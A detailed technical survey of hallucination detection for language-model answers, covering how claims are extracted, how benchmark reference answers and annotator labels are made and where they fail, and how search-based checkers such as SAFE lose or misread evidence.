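A claim can look complete but lack context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. An extractor reduces a sentence about the episode to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, leading the checker to reject a claim that was true in context. A checker can also reach the right verdict from irrelevant evidence. For example, it may use a page about a John Miller who designs buildings to support "Miller has been described as an architect", a claim taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

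Metropolitansky and Larson measured the effect of missing context by having a language model add as much context as possible to each extracted claim, then searching for evidence on both versions. With Google Search, the verdict changed for between 11.5% and 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. For another 8% to 10%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. Reading the claims without searching for evidence may reveal fewer of these problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and judged that only 3.2% needed more context. The two studies used different answers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but readers would probably not have flagged "John Smith supports government regulations" as needing more context.

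Extraction can also remove a hedge, a word or phrase that limits the speaker's commitment. The parliamentary annotation scheme gives the example of "a grant of up to NIS 4,000" (new Israeli shekels). If the extractor writes "the grant is NIS 4,000", the checker may reject a sentence that was correct. Similarly, dropping "according to the company" turns a report of what someone said into a statement of fact. Schmidt and colleagues found that language models often omitted conditions or overgeneralised when they split text.

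The opposite error makes an answer look better than it is. In an example from *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025), a splitter rewrites a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty with his correct date of birth, so the checker approves a claim that was not in the answer.

Testing whether the original text entails each extracted claim should catch claims that drop a hedge or silently correct an error. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore passed this test, as did 97% of those from SAFE and 89% of those from DnD, a method that splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

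### When every claim is true

Even if every claim were extracted perfectly, a checker that checks each claim separately would miss errors in how the claims relate to each other. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing with John first suggests that it provoked the violence, although each event happened.

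They built 1,303 test cases of this kind from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in a summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new text in the shuffled order. FActScore distinguished the true summaries from the altered ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. GPT-4o-mini, the model that FActScore used in this test, reached only 0.64 when it read the whole text at once. Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the facts, and did over 8% better than earlier methods that judge separate claims or sentences.

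Omissions can mislead too, but FActScore measures only precision, the share of stated claims that have support, so an answer with few claims can score 100%. SAFE's designers added a measure of recall, which *FactReasoner* also uses. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the target number of supported claims, recall is S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, an answer containing five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1@K of 0.40. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 24 has an F1@K of 0.91.

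The choice of K is arbitrary (Marinescu and colleagues used the median number of claims per answer), and twenty trivial facts count as much toward it as twenty important ones. The benchmark JSFactCheckBench labels the importance of each claim. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) shows why importance matters. It measured how many facts survived a discussion among language models and whether the surviving facts would mislead a reader. Results that kept more facts were less likely to mislead, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 for ethics cases and −0.31 for news). Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could mislead a reader even when much of the rest survived.

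### Judging sentences and passages whole

The verifier misses lost context, dropped hedges and misleading order because it is given fragments instead of the original text. This is the main argument for judging whole sentences or passages, and several tests support it.

Huang trained a small model to split text into claims that together cover the original, follow from it and do not repeat one another. The model did well by his measures, with 99% of its claims following from the source. He then used it to split statements from a public collection, where each is paired with a source document, and gave the claims to seven existing checkers. All seven did worse than they had on the undivided statements. The best fell from 74.7% to 72.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported statements. With claims from GPT-4, the best checker reached 73.3% and three weaker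 ones improved slightly.

TriQua's designers found the same pattern on 1,590 short statements that came with evidence. For all five underlying models, judging each statement whole gave a higher F1 than splitting it with TriQua. The difference was small for one model (86.2% against 85.9%) and larger for another (87.6% against 83.5%).

Part of the cause is the rule that a statement passes only if every claim in it passes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a statement made of five true claims passes only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that TriQua fell short mainly because it rejected supported statements, though a review of 50 such cases traced some to faulty labels.

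The case for splitting is stronger when a long answer comes without evidence, because a verdict on each claim shows the reader which part to distrust and a narrow claim makes a better search query. The system in *ElementCheck* judges simple sentences whole and examines complex ones part by part, keeping the full sentence in view so that negations and hedges aren't lost. On 2,468 sentences that all the compared methods had covered, its balanced accuracy at separating supported from unsupported sentences was 73.8%, close to VeriScore's 74.4%. When the task also required distinguishing contradiction from missing evidence, it scored 57.1% and VeriScore scored 51.8%. It needed about 21 searches per answer, compared with VeriScore's 34.

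In a further experiment in *ElementCheck*, the verifier caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences when it ran one search per sentence. Doubling the number of search results did not help. When the system turned the uncertain parts of a sentence into new claims and searched again, it caught 52%, but it also rejected more supported sentences.

In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) give one model the whole text and ask it to split the statement into parts, find evidence for each part in the source and then give a verdict. Across three datasets, this raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 percentage points compared with simply asking for a verdict. In a smaller experiment with eight models, they added the instructions one at a time. Average accuracy was 74.1% when the models were simply asked for a verdict and 73.3% when they were only told to split the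 statement. It reached 76.4% when the models also had to distinguish contradiction from missing evidence and point to the evidence for each part.

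## Reference answers and human labels: how ground truth is made and where it fails

After dividing an answer into claims, a checker uses a reference, which is someone's record of the facts, to determine which claims are true. Anyone testing the checker also relies on a reference, as well as on labels, which are annotators' verdicts. Researchers often call both references and labels "ground truth", although either can be wrong.

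Reference answers can be out of date. India has overtaken China as the country with the most people, but the reference answer in SelfAware, a question set from 2023, is still China, as Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025). An annotator who follows this reference will label the true answer "India" as a hallucination, so a detector loses a point for accepting it and gains one for flagging it. Even with a correct reference, the label could be wrong because the annotator misread the answer, or because careful people could judge it either way.

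### Fixing a single right answer

OpenAI tried to avoid most of these problems in SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, by restricting what could be asked (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Annotators had to write questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Each writer linked to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

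As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Fifteen of these were actually right, and 13 were the annotator's own mistakes, such as giving only the year or misreading a page. The other 28 revealed real faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3%. In some cases, good sources conflicted. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers. One asked what year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

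The true rate may be higher than 3%, because annotators who rely on the same source can agree on a wrong answer, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The search for hard questions may also have let in faulty references. Annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong, judged against the annotator's answer. A question with a false reference passes that test easily, since any model that answers correctly will contradict the reference.

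### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

In 2025 a team at Google cleaned the set. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced it to 1,000 questions in these steps:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (original set) | | 4,326 |
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Similar meaning to another question | 224 | 2,871 |
| Similar wording to another question | 207 | 2,664 |
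| Wishes of the source's publisher | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 | 1,218 |
| Conflicting sources, answer not a number | 101 | 1,117 |
| Conflicting sources, answer a number | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers, so the overall reduction of 77% does not mean that three quarters of SimpleQA was bad. Half of the cut questions were duplicates or near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded), and another 809 were removed because the publishers of their source pages restrict how AI companies may use their sites. Only the two steps on conflicting sources, which reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,073, dealt mainly with the reliability of the references.

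Those two steps removed 145 questions, or 12% of those left by the earlier steps, which is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. But the two figures measure different things. Haas and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, even where the reference may have been right, and they corrected some references without removing the question. When choosing among similar questions, they had also preferred those that three leading models all got wrong, which again favours questions with false references. The 12% therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of the original set.

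They also changed what counted as a match. The old grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. A model asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 answered 2,111,532 and failed because the reference was 2,111,578. The new reference accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. Generally, counts up to 50 must match exactly, numbers up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger numbers by about 5%. How much precision to require is a judgment, and one could dispute it here because the question asked for the exact number of visitors.

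The changes affected scores considerably. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the team removed the questions with conflicting sources, and to 58.4 when they added the numerical ranges, although the model itself had not changed. It then fell to 55.6 when they dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for improvement. Because of that last step, models score about the same on average on the old and new sets, so the similar averages don't show that the faulty references made no difference. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set, but it was one of the three models whose mistakes had guided the choice of questions, so some of the drop probably comes from the selection.

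Haas and colleagues report that models with web search answer the 1,000 questions almost perfectly. This suggests that the reference answers are correct, but the evidence isn't independent, because the team had used models with search to find the conflicts.

### References that expire

Excluding questions whose answers change is simple, but it removes much of what people want to know. Many older question sets include such questions. Jiang and colleagues took the time-sensitive questions from five of these sets and used a program to look up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date, depending on the set. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated.

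The highest figure, 64%, is for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from 2019. It is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of those answers reversed in six years. Errors by the look-up program probably account for part of the figure. When annotators reviewed a sample of the program's answers, about one in ten did not match the pages it had found, and the annotators did not check whether the pages themselves were right. The direction of the finding is surely correct, but the size is doubtful.

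The alternative is to keep such questions and date every label. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, do this in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese collection built from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. One question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. For 46% of the questions, the correct answer can change over time. The team drew 170 answers from a pool of eleven language models, used software to split them into claims, and kept 1,913 claims after cleaning. Unless a claim names its own date, its label holds as of the day the team collected the evidence, and the checker under test can receive that date along with the claim.

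A reference date gives the label a definite meaning, but it made only a modest difference to the six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers. It changed their macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for only three of them. The date also doesn't keep the collection current. A checker that searches today's web has to ignore everything that has happened since the reference date, or verdicts that are correct today will count as errors wherever the facts have changed.

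### Which pages count as evidence

Niwa and colleagues also limited evidence in advance to 1,397 web domains, belonging to government bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on certain topics. They left out blogs, as well as two fact-checking sites whose articles might already contain the verdict. For each claim, a program ran one search and kept up to ten pages from the approved domains. Three professional annotators then judged the claim from these pages and recorded the passage they relied on.

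An allowlist limits which publishers' pages can be used, but it doesn't guarantee that those pages are correct. Company sites under the Japanese co.jp domain supplied 172 of the 667 pages that the annotators relied on, and a company is not a neutral source about its own products. Still, a reader who doubts a label can check the passage behind it, which is impossible when a label comes without its source.

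The labels came out as follows:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Cannot be evaluated (opinions, advice and the like) | 175 | 9.1% |

The label "not enough information" means only that the search did not settle whether a claim was true. All but two of the 1,913 claims had at least one page to check against, but for 559 (29%) the pages were not enough to decide. The evidence may have been in an eleventh page, or in a PDF, a format the team excluded because reading long documents takes too much time. All 559 claims would count as hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion, but whether they are factually correct is unknown.

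The annotation rules treat negative claims differently. For example, annotators label the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced an early start to extreme heat "supported" if none of the pages mentions such an announcement. This is reasonable when an announcement would almost certainly have appeared on the approved sites, but risky otherwise.

The rule for combining the three annotators' verdicts also reflects the fact that they had to search for evidence. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", so one annotator who finds a passage outweighs two who find nothing. The reasoning is that people are more likely to overlook evidence than to imagine it, but the rule also lets one careless reader decide the label. When "supported" and "refuted" conflict, the majority verdict is used. As a check, two further annotators relabelled 50 claims,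 and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the two annotators were given the passages used in the original judgements, so their agreement shows that people interpret the passages alike, not that the first annotators had found the right ones.

Labelling each claim this way took nine minutes of work in total and cost about $7.50. The answers in JSFactCheckBench contain 11 claims on average, so labelling a thousand answers would cost around $85,000. This expense largely explains why test sets are small and why so many researchers use a language model to label claims.

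Niwa and colleagues had the annotators record how important each claim was to the question. For example, "Calling an ambulance is generally free" answers the question directly, while a remark that the hospital may charge for treatment is a side claim. Direct answers made up 25% of the claims and side claims 65%. When given the text of the page the annotators had relied on, all six models judged direct answers less accurately than side claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three models. The mix of labels was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference.

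An overall score can hide lower accuracy on direct answers, because side claims make up most of it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but judged only 67.0% of the direct answers correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 74.1% overall and 70.7% on direct answers, so it is the better choice for a user who mainly cares whether the question was answered correctly.

The recorded evidence also made it possible to test the six models on the deciding passage alone. Their macro-F1 scores then lay within 0.08 of one another, but the spread grew to 0.25 when they had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten pages. A test that always supplies the right passage would have made the models look about equally good.

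### Wrong labels and unclear cases

Even with the right document in hand, annotators mislabel some items. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 public benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and its label indicates whether the document supports the statement. Checking every item by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so they narrowed the search:

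1. Four language models judged every item and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. A further model, prompted as three separate judges, assessed whether the dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Items stayed in only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of these and noted whether the model was right and whether the case was debatable.

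They found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the total) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). In the other 68 cases the model had made a mistake. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items into a separate set called GrayFacts, leaving a cleaned set called ClearFacts.

These changes altered the ranking of the nine systems they compared. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell from second place to fifth:

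| System | Macro-F1 before | Rank | Macro-F1 after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Every system scored higher on the cleaned set, but MiniCheck gained the least. Label errors can easily reverse the ranking of two checkers. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a checker that is right about every item scores only 93.3% accuracy, and a weaker checker can score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

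Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items into four kinds, apart from a few that fitted none of them:

- **Contextual** (38%): the document leaves something out. An article describes the career of a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson. The description fits, but the article does not give his first name.
- **Linguistic** (30%): the wording allows more than one reading. After a bookmaker's offensive tweet about Newcastle United, a spokesperson explained that it was a joke and that no offence was meant. The statement has the company apologising. Some readers would call that an apology and others wouldn't.
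- **Knowledge** (20%): the verdict depends on a fact from outside the document. A table of the sounds of Araona, a language, includes the phonetic symbol ɲ. The statement mentions the Spanish letter ñ, which stands for that sound, but only a reader who knows this can confirm it.
- **Numerical** (10%): the verdict depends on rounding. The document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds and the statement gives it as around 198.

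The last example hardly seems ambiguous, since "around" covers a difference of a tenth of a pound. The others are real difficulties that even careful annotators could not remove. Each benchmark needs rules for whether the checker may use outside knowledge and how much it may infer, and the 14 benchmarks did not all use the same rules.

The researchers inspected only items where at least one model's verdict differed from the label. They would have missed any mistake shared by the annotators and all four models, so 117 is probably an undercount. Before the search, they had used a language model to discard statements too vague to check, which removed about 42% of the original material. They therefore warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, where ambiguous statements may be more common.

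The selection also affects the scores on GrayFacts. o1 reached a macro-F1 of only 9.4, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (13.5) and far below what guessing would give. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label unclear cases differently, which may be part of the reason. But an item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's verdict contradicted its label and came with a convincing explanation. Other strong models will tend to reach the same verdicts, so the selection itself partly explains their low scores. MiniCheck, which is less similar to those models, scored 30.9. The same effect may have exaggerated MiniCheck's fall in the main ranking. The four models used to dispute the labels were not ranked, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them. People had to confirm each correction, but they did not look for errors that only MiniCheck's verdicts would have revealed.

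Errors in a benchmark tend to persist once it is public. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that later benchmarks had copied mistakes unchanged from older datasets. Its method fits a statistical model to the answers of 114 language models and picks out items on which the more capable models are more likely to be marked wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests and comparisons of pairs of answers, not hallucination tests. The scores from one scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

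### What annotators overlook

Annotators who already know the right answer label consistently. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people checked 17 models' answers against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98. Agreement is lower when annotators have less information. Annotators of real conversations with chatbots in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reached 0.59 on a version of kappa for more than two people, and those in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reached 0.46.

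Long answers are harder still, because the errors are surrounded by correct text. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read the answers in sections of roughly a paragraph. The readers agreed unanimously on 1,339 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had several readers, and they found an error in only six of those 1,339.

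GPT-5 then searched the same answers and flagged hundreds of further possible errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed 834 sections, and the readers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 about nearly all of them. In 70% of comparisons between a first reader and a medical expert, the reader had passed a section in which the expert found an error. In under 3%, the reader had marked an error and the expert found none. Because the sections were mostly ones already in dispute, 70% isn't the rate at which readers miss errors in general. The experts also saw the comments of whoever had questioned the section, which may have swayed them. GPT-5 couldn't have replaced the readers, because it also passed many sections that the experts rejected.

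Two medical experts reviewed the same 114 sections and agreed little more often than chance would predict. Both found an error in 90 sections and neither did in 2, so they agreed on 92, or 81%. Because both found errors in most sections, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore only about 0.05 on a kappa-like scale. That value is low partly because the sample is lopsided and partly because the experts did disagree. They split on 22 sections, which is enough to make a single expert's opinion an unreliable standard.

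In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy directly. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and secretly included some claims with known answers. One in five of these hidden claims was supported, and the rest contained errors the researchers had planted. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Given the proportions, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. The specialists had published in the field, were working on the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

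### Majority vote, adjudication and keeping the disagreement

Asking several annotators and taking the majority verdict can make up for the unreliability of any one of them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls this easy to implement and often hard to beat with more complex methods. It works well when annotators' mistakes are random and less common than their correct verdicts. Neither condition holds for hidden errors in a long text, because most readers miss them.

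The rule for combining votes can matter as much as the votes. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, compare two collections of news summaries, each with labels from three experts. In SummEval, a summary counts as free of hallucination only if all three give it full marks for consistency. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of the three accept it. Suppose that each annotator overlooks a given error 60% of the time, wrongly flags a sound text 5% of the time, and works independently of the others:

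| Rule | Errors that go unlabelled | Sound texts labelled as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must flag the text | 65% | 1% |
| One flag is enough | 22% | 14% |

The majority rule misses more errors than a single annotator would. When errors are easy to overlook, even a lone dissenting vote is worth checking. This is the reason for adjudication, in which another person examines the disputed items and decides.

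Adjudication depends heavily on what the adjudicator sees. Atasoy and colleagues had two language models judge the summaries, and two of the researchers then reviewed up to 100 cases per collection in which the models and the original label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases for QAGS-C and 87% for SummEval. However, the reviewers could read the models' explanations, while the original annotators had no chance to defend their labels. A fairer comparison would hide which verdict came from a model or supply an argument for each side. The reviewers also did not re-examine labels that both models accepted, so this method cannot find mistakes that the models share with the annotators.

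Huang and colleagues make adjudication a continuing process. Each label comes with a written reason. When a new checker disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence, and an auditor compares the two arguments and keeps the better one. Over four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. People seem to be much better at choosing between two arguments than at finding the error themselves, although the improvement also depended on the quality of the arguments. However, scores from different versions of such a benchmark are not comparable, so anyone reporting a score has to name the version.

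Neither method helps much if the question itself is contested. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, includes the claim that most states openly regard the structure of the UN Security Council as seriously lacking in legitimacy. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports "most states". The project's senior experts settle such cases, which produces a label and makes the standard more consistent, but "most" and "openly" remain imprecise. It would help more to rewrite the claim around something annotators can count, such as how many governments criticised the Council's structure in a given year's General Assembly speeches.

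Some apparent disputes are errors. The fact-checkers at *NewsBench* reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One report, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. It therefore makes sense to review disagreements first, and to treat a claim as contested only if people still disagree after everyone has seen the same evidence.

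For those cases, the remaining option is to publish the individual verdicts instead of a single label. If three of five experts reject a claim, a detector that gives it a 60% chance of being false matches the split in expert opinion exactly, but scoring it against a single label would penalise it for lack of confidence. Publishing verdicts this way requires several per claim, which few projects can afford. Valjakka and colleagues, for instance, had a second annotator label only 300 of their 900 answers, and they used the first annotator's labels throughout, even for the 29 answers on which the two disagreed.

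An easier compromise is to report results on clear and unclear items separately, as Seo and colleagues did. Their two best systems, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85% of the clear items and 69% of the unclear ones, which suggests that the unclear items are difficult in themselves and not just badly labelled. Dropping them would make the ranking more trustworthy but the test less realistic, since a detector in use will have to handle ambiguous cases like the unnamed Richardson and the statement that may or may not be an apology.

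## Searching for evidence: what retrieval adds and where it fails

Most answers come without a document to check them against, so a checker has to find its own evidence. The search may miss the page that settles the claim, or the model that reads the page may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A better search engine would help only with the first problem.

### One claim from query to verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate the procedure with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". It takes three passages to settle it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Their simplest checker works in four steps:

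1. It uses the claim itself as the search query.
2. It ranks the stored passages by the words they share with the claim and again by similarity of meaning, then merges the two rankings into a list of up to 40.
3. A second model scores each passage on the list against the claim, and at most eight go forward.
4. A language model acting as judge reads the claim and these passages, and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

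The passage about Alder is the hardest to find, because "France" is the only content word it shares with the claim. If the judge receives only the other two passages, it should answer "not enough information". A more elaborate checker could then run another search for the country Alder is in. If the passage about Alder placed it in Belgium, the right verdict would be "refuted".

### SAFE and its successors

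SAFE, the 2024 checker, does this for every fact in a long answer and by default sends Google five queries per fact. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any where it made the same mistake as the annotators. Its developers called this performance superhuman, and some experts questioned what the word meant. A system that outperforms one group of annotators may not outperform a professional fact-checker.

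Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE again on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with free use of the internet judged each fact, and SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5%. The researchers' own checker, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%. It first checks facts against a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search for each fact the page does not support. BAFE took 7 minutes and cost $0.07 per answer, compared with 29 minutes and $0.49 for SAFE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's extra searches helped little because many returned the same results, and because the short extracts in search results can mislead without their context.

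Newer checkers read whole documents. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for long AI-written research reports, first reads the full report to understand the claim, then writes several queries and summarises the documents it finds. It asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. On 621 sentences from such reports, DeepFact-Eval classified 83.4% correctly and SAFE 55.9%, with both using GPT-4.1. The published scores imply that about 61% of the sentences had support, so a checker that approved every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE.

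The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the experts had read its arguments before revising the benchmark's labels. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per sentence. Checking sentences in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76.3%.

### What a failed search shows

SAFE did badly on the research reports mainly because it rejected supported sentences, accepting only 41% of them. Slightly over half of the sentences it rejected had support, as calculated from the published scores. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers working from short extracts often default to "unsupported" when their search fails.

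How much a failed search shows depends on how often the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose that 80% of the claims in an answer are true, and that a checker finds support for 90% of the true claims and, by mistake, for 5% of the false ones. The probability that a claim without support is true is then

0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.30

If the checker finds support for only half of the true claims, the same calculation gives 0.68, so a claim without support would still be more likely true than false.

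Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this fact as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not include it, although the film's page confirms it. BAFE searches more widely but still counts a fact as an error if neither of its searches supports it. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels statements "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts them and "Unknown" if the evidence leaves them open. This is more accurate, but someone still has to decide whether to show users the "Unknown" statements.

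Several pages that agree can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a page is four times as likely to contain the claim if it is true than if it is false. One such page raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.80. Three pages whose writers researched the claim independently raise it to 64/65, or about 0.98. If two of the writers copied the third, the probability is still 0.80, but a checker that only counts pages will treat both cases the same.

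Copying can also make old information look new. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that includes new pages repeating outdated claims. In one example, an unreliable site republishes in 2026 the claim that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four Album of the Year wins, which had been correct until February 2024. A checker that trusts the newest page will accept the outdated claim.

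Chatbots may also agree because they draw on the same source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, even though five of the six regional news services in the study publish in languages other than English.

### Finding the evidence and using it

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often each step fails. They ran 293 claims through their checker in two settings, using the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, as the judge in both. About two thirds of the claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and the rest came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. In the easy setting, the checker searched a small store of evidence selected by annotators. In the hard setting, it searched all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims and a collection of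 archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

These are the errors on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence:

| What happened to the evidence | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but dropped at selection | 2 | 3 |
| Complete, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| (Technical failure) | 4 | 2 |
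| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the easy setting, 56 of the 62 errors occurred even though the complete evidence was available. In 33 of the 56, the final verdict was "not enough information", although the evidence was enough for the annotators to decide. In 15 of these cases, the judge had not decided either way. In the other 18, it had, but an automatic rule overrode its verdict.

One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The checker retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly treated this as refuting the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A rule requires a supporting passage for that verdict, and there was none, so the program changed it to "not enough information". In another case, the program treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes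 to states", so it applied a rule meant for claims about who said what.

Some of the 15 cases in which the judge declined are debatable. It did not accept a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as proof that the film is not horror. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge required evidence about the event itself.

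In the hard setting, accuracy over all claims fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Evidence was missing from the store or not retrieved in 65 of the 90 errors shown in the table. All 37 cases of missing evidence come from AVeriTeC, where the archived collections often lacked a page that the annotators had cited. A missing page doesn't prove that the search caused the error, because another page may contain the same information. The checker was right about 23 of the 60 claims with a cited page missing. For AVeriTeC, the easy setting traces the annotators' written answers, while the hard setting traces only whether the pages they cited were retrieved, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

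The Wikipedia claims show a different problem. The checker made 27 errors in each setting on claims with recorded evidence, and the loss came almost entirely from claims labeled "not enough information". It got 49 of these 65 right in the easy setting, where the store often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 in the hard setting. With all of Wikipedia available, it found related pages and nearly always decided that they supported or refuted the claim. The researchers did not check whether any of these verdicts were justified, so some of the labels may be wrong.

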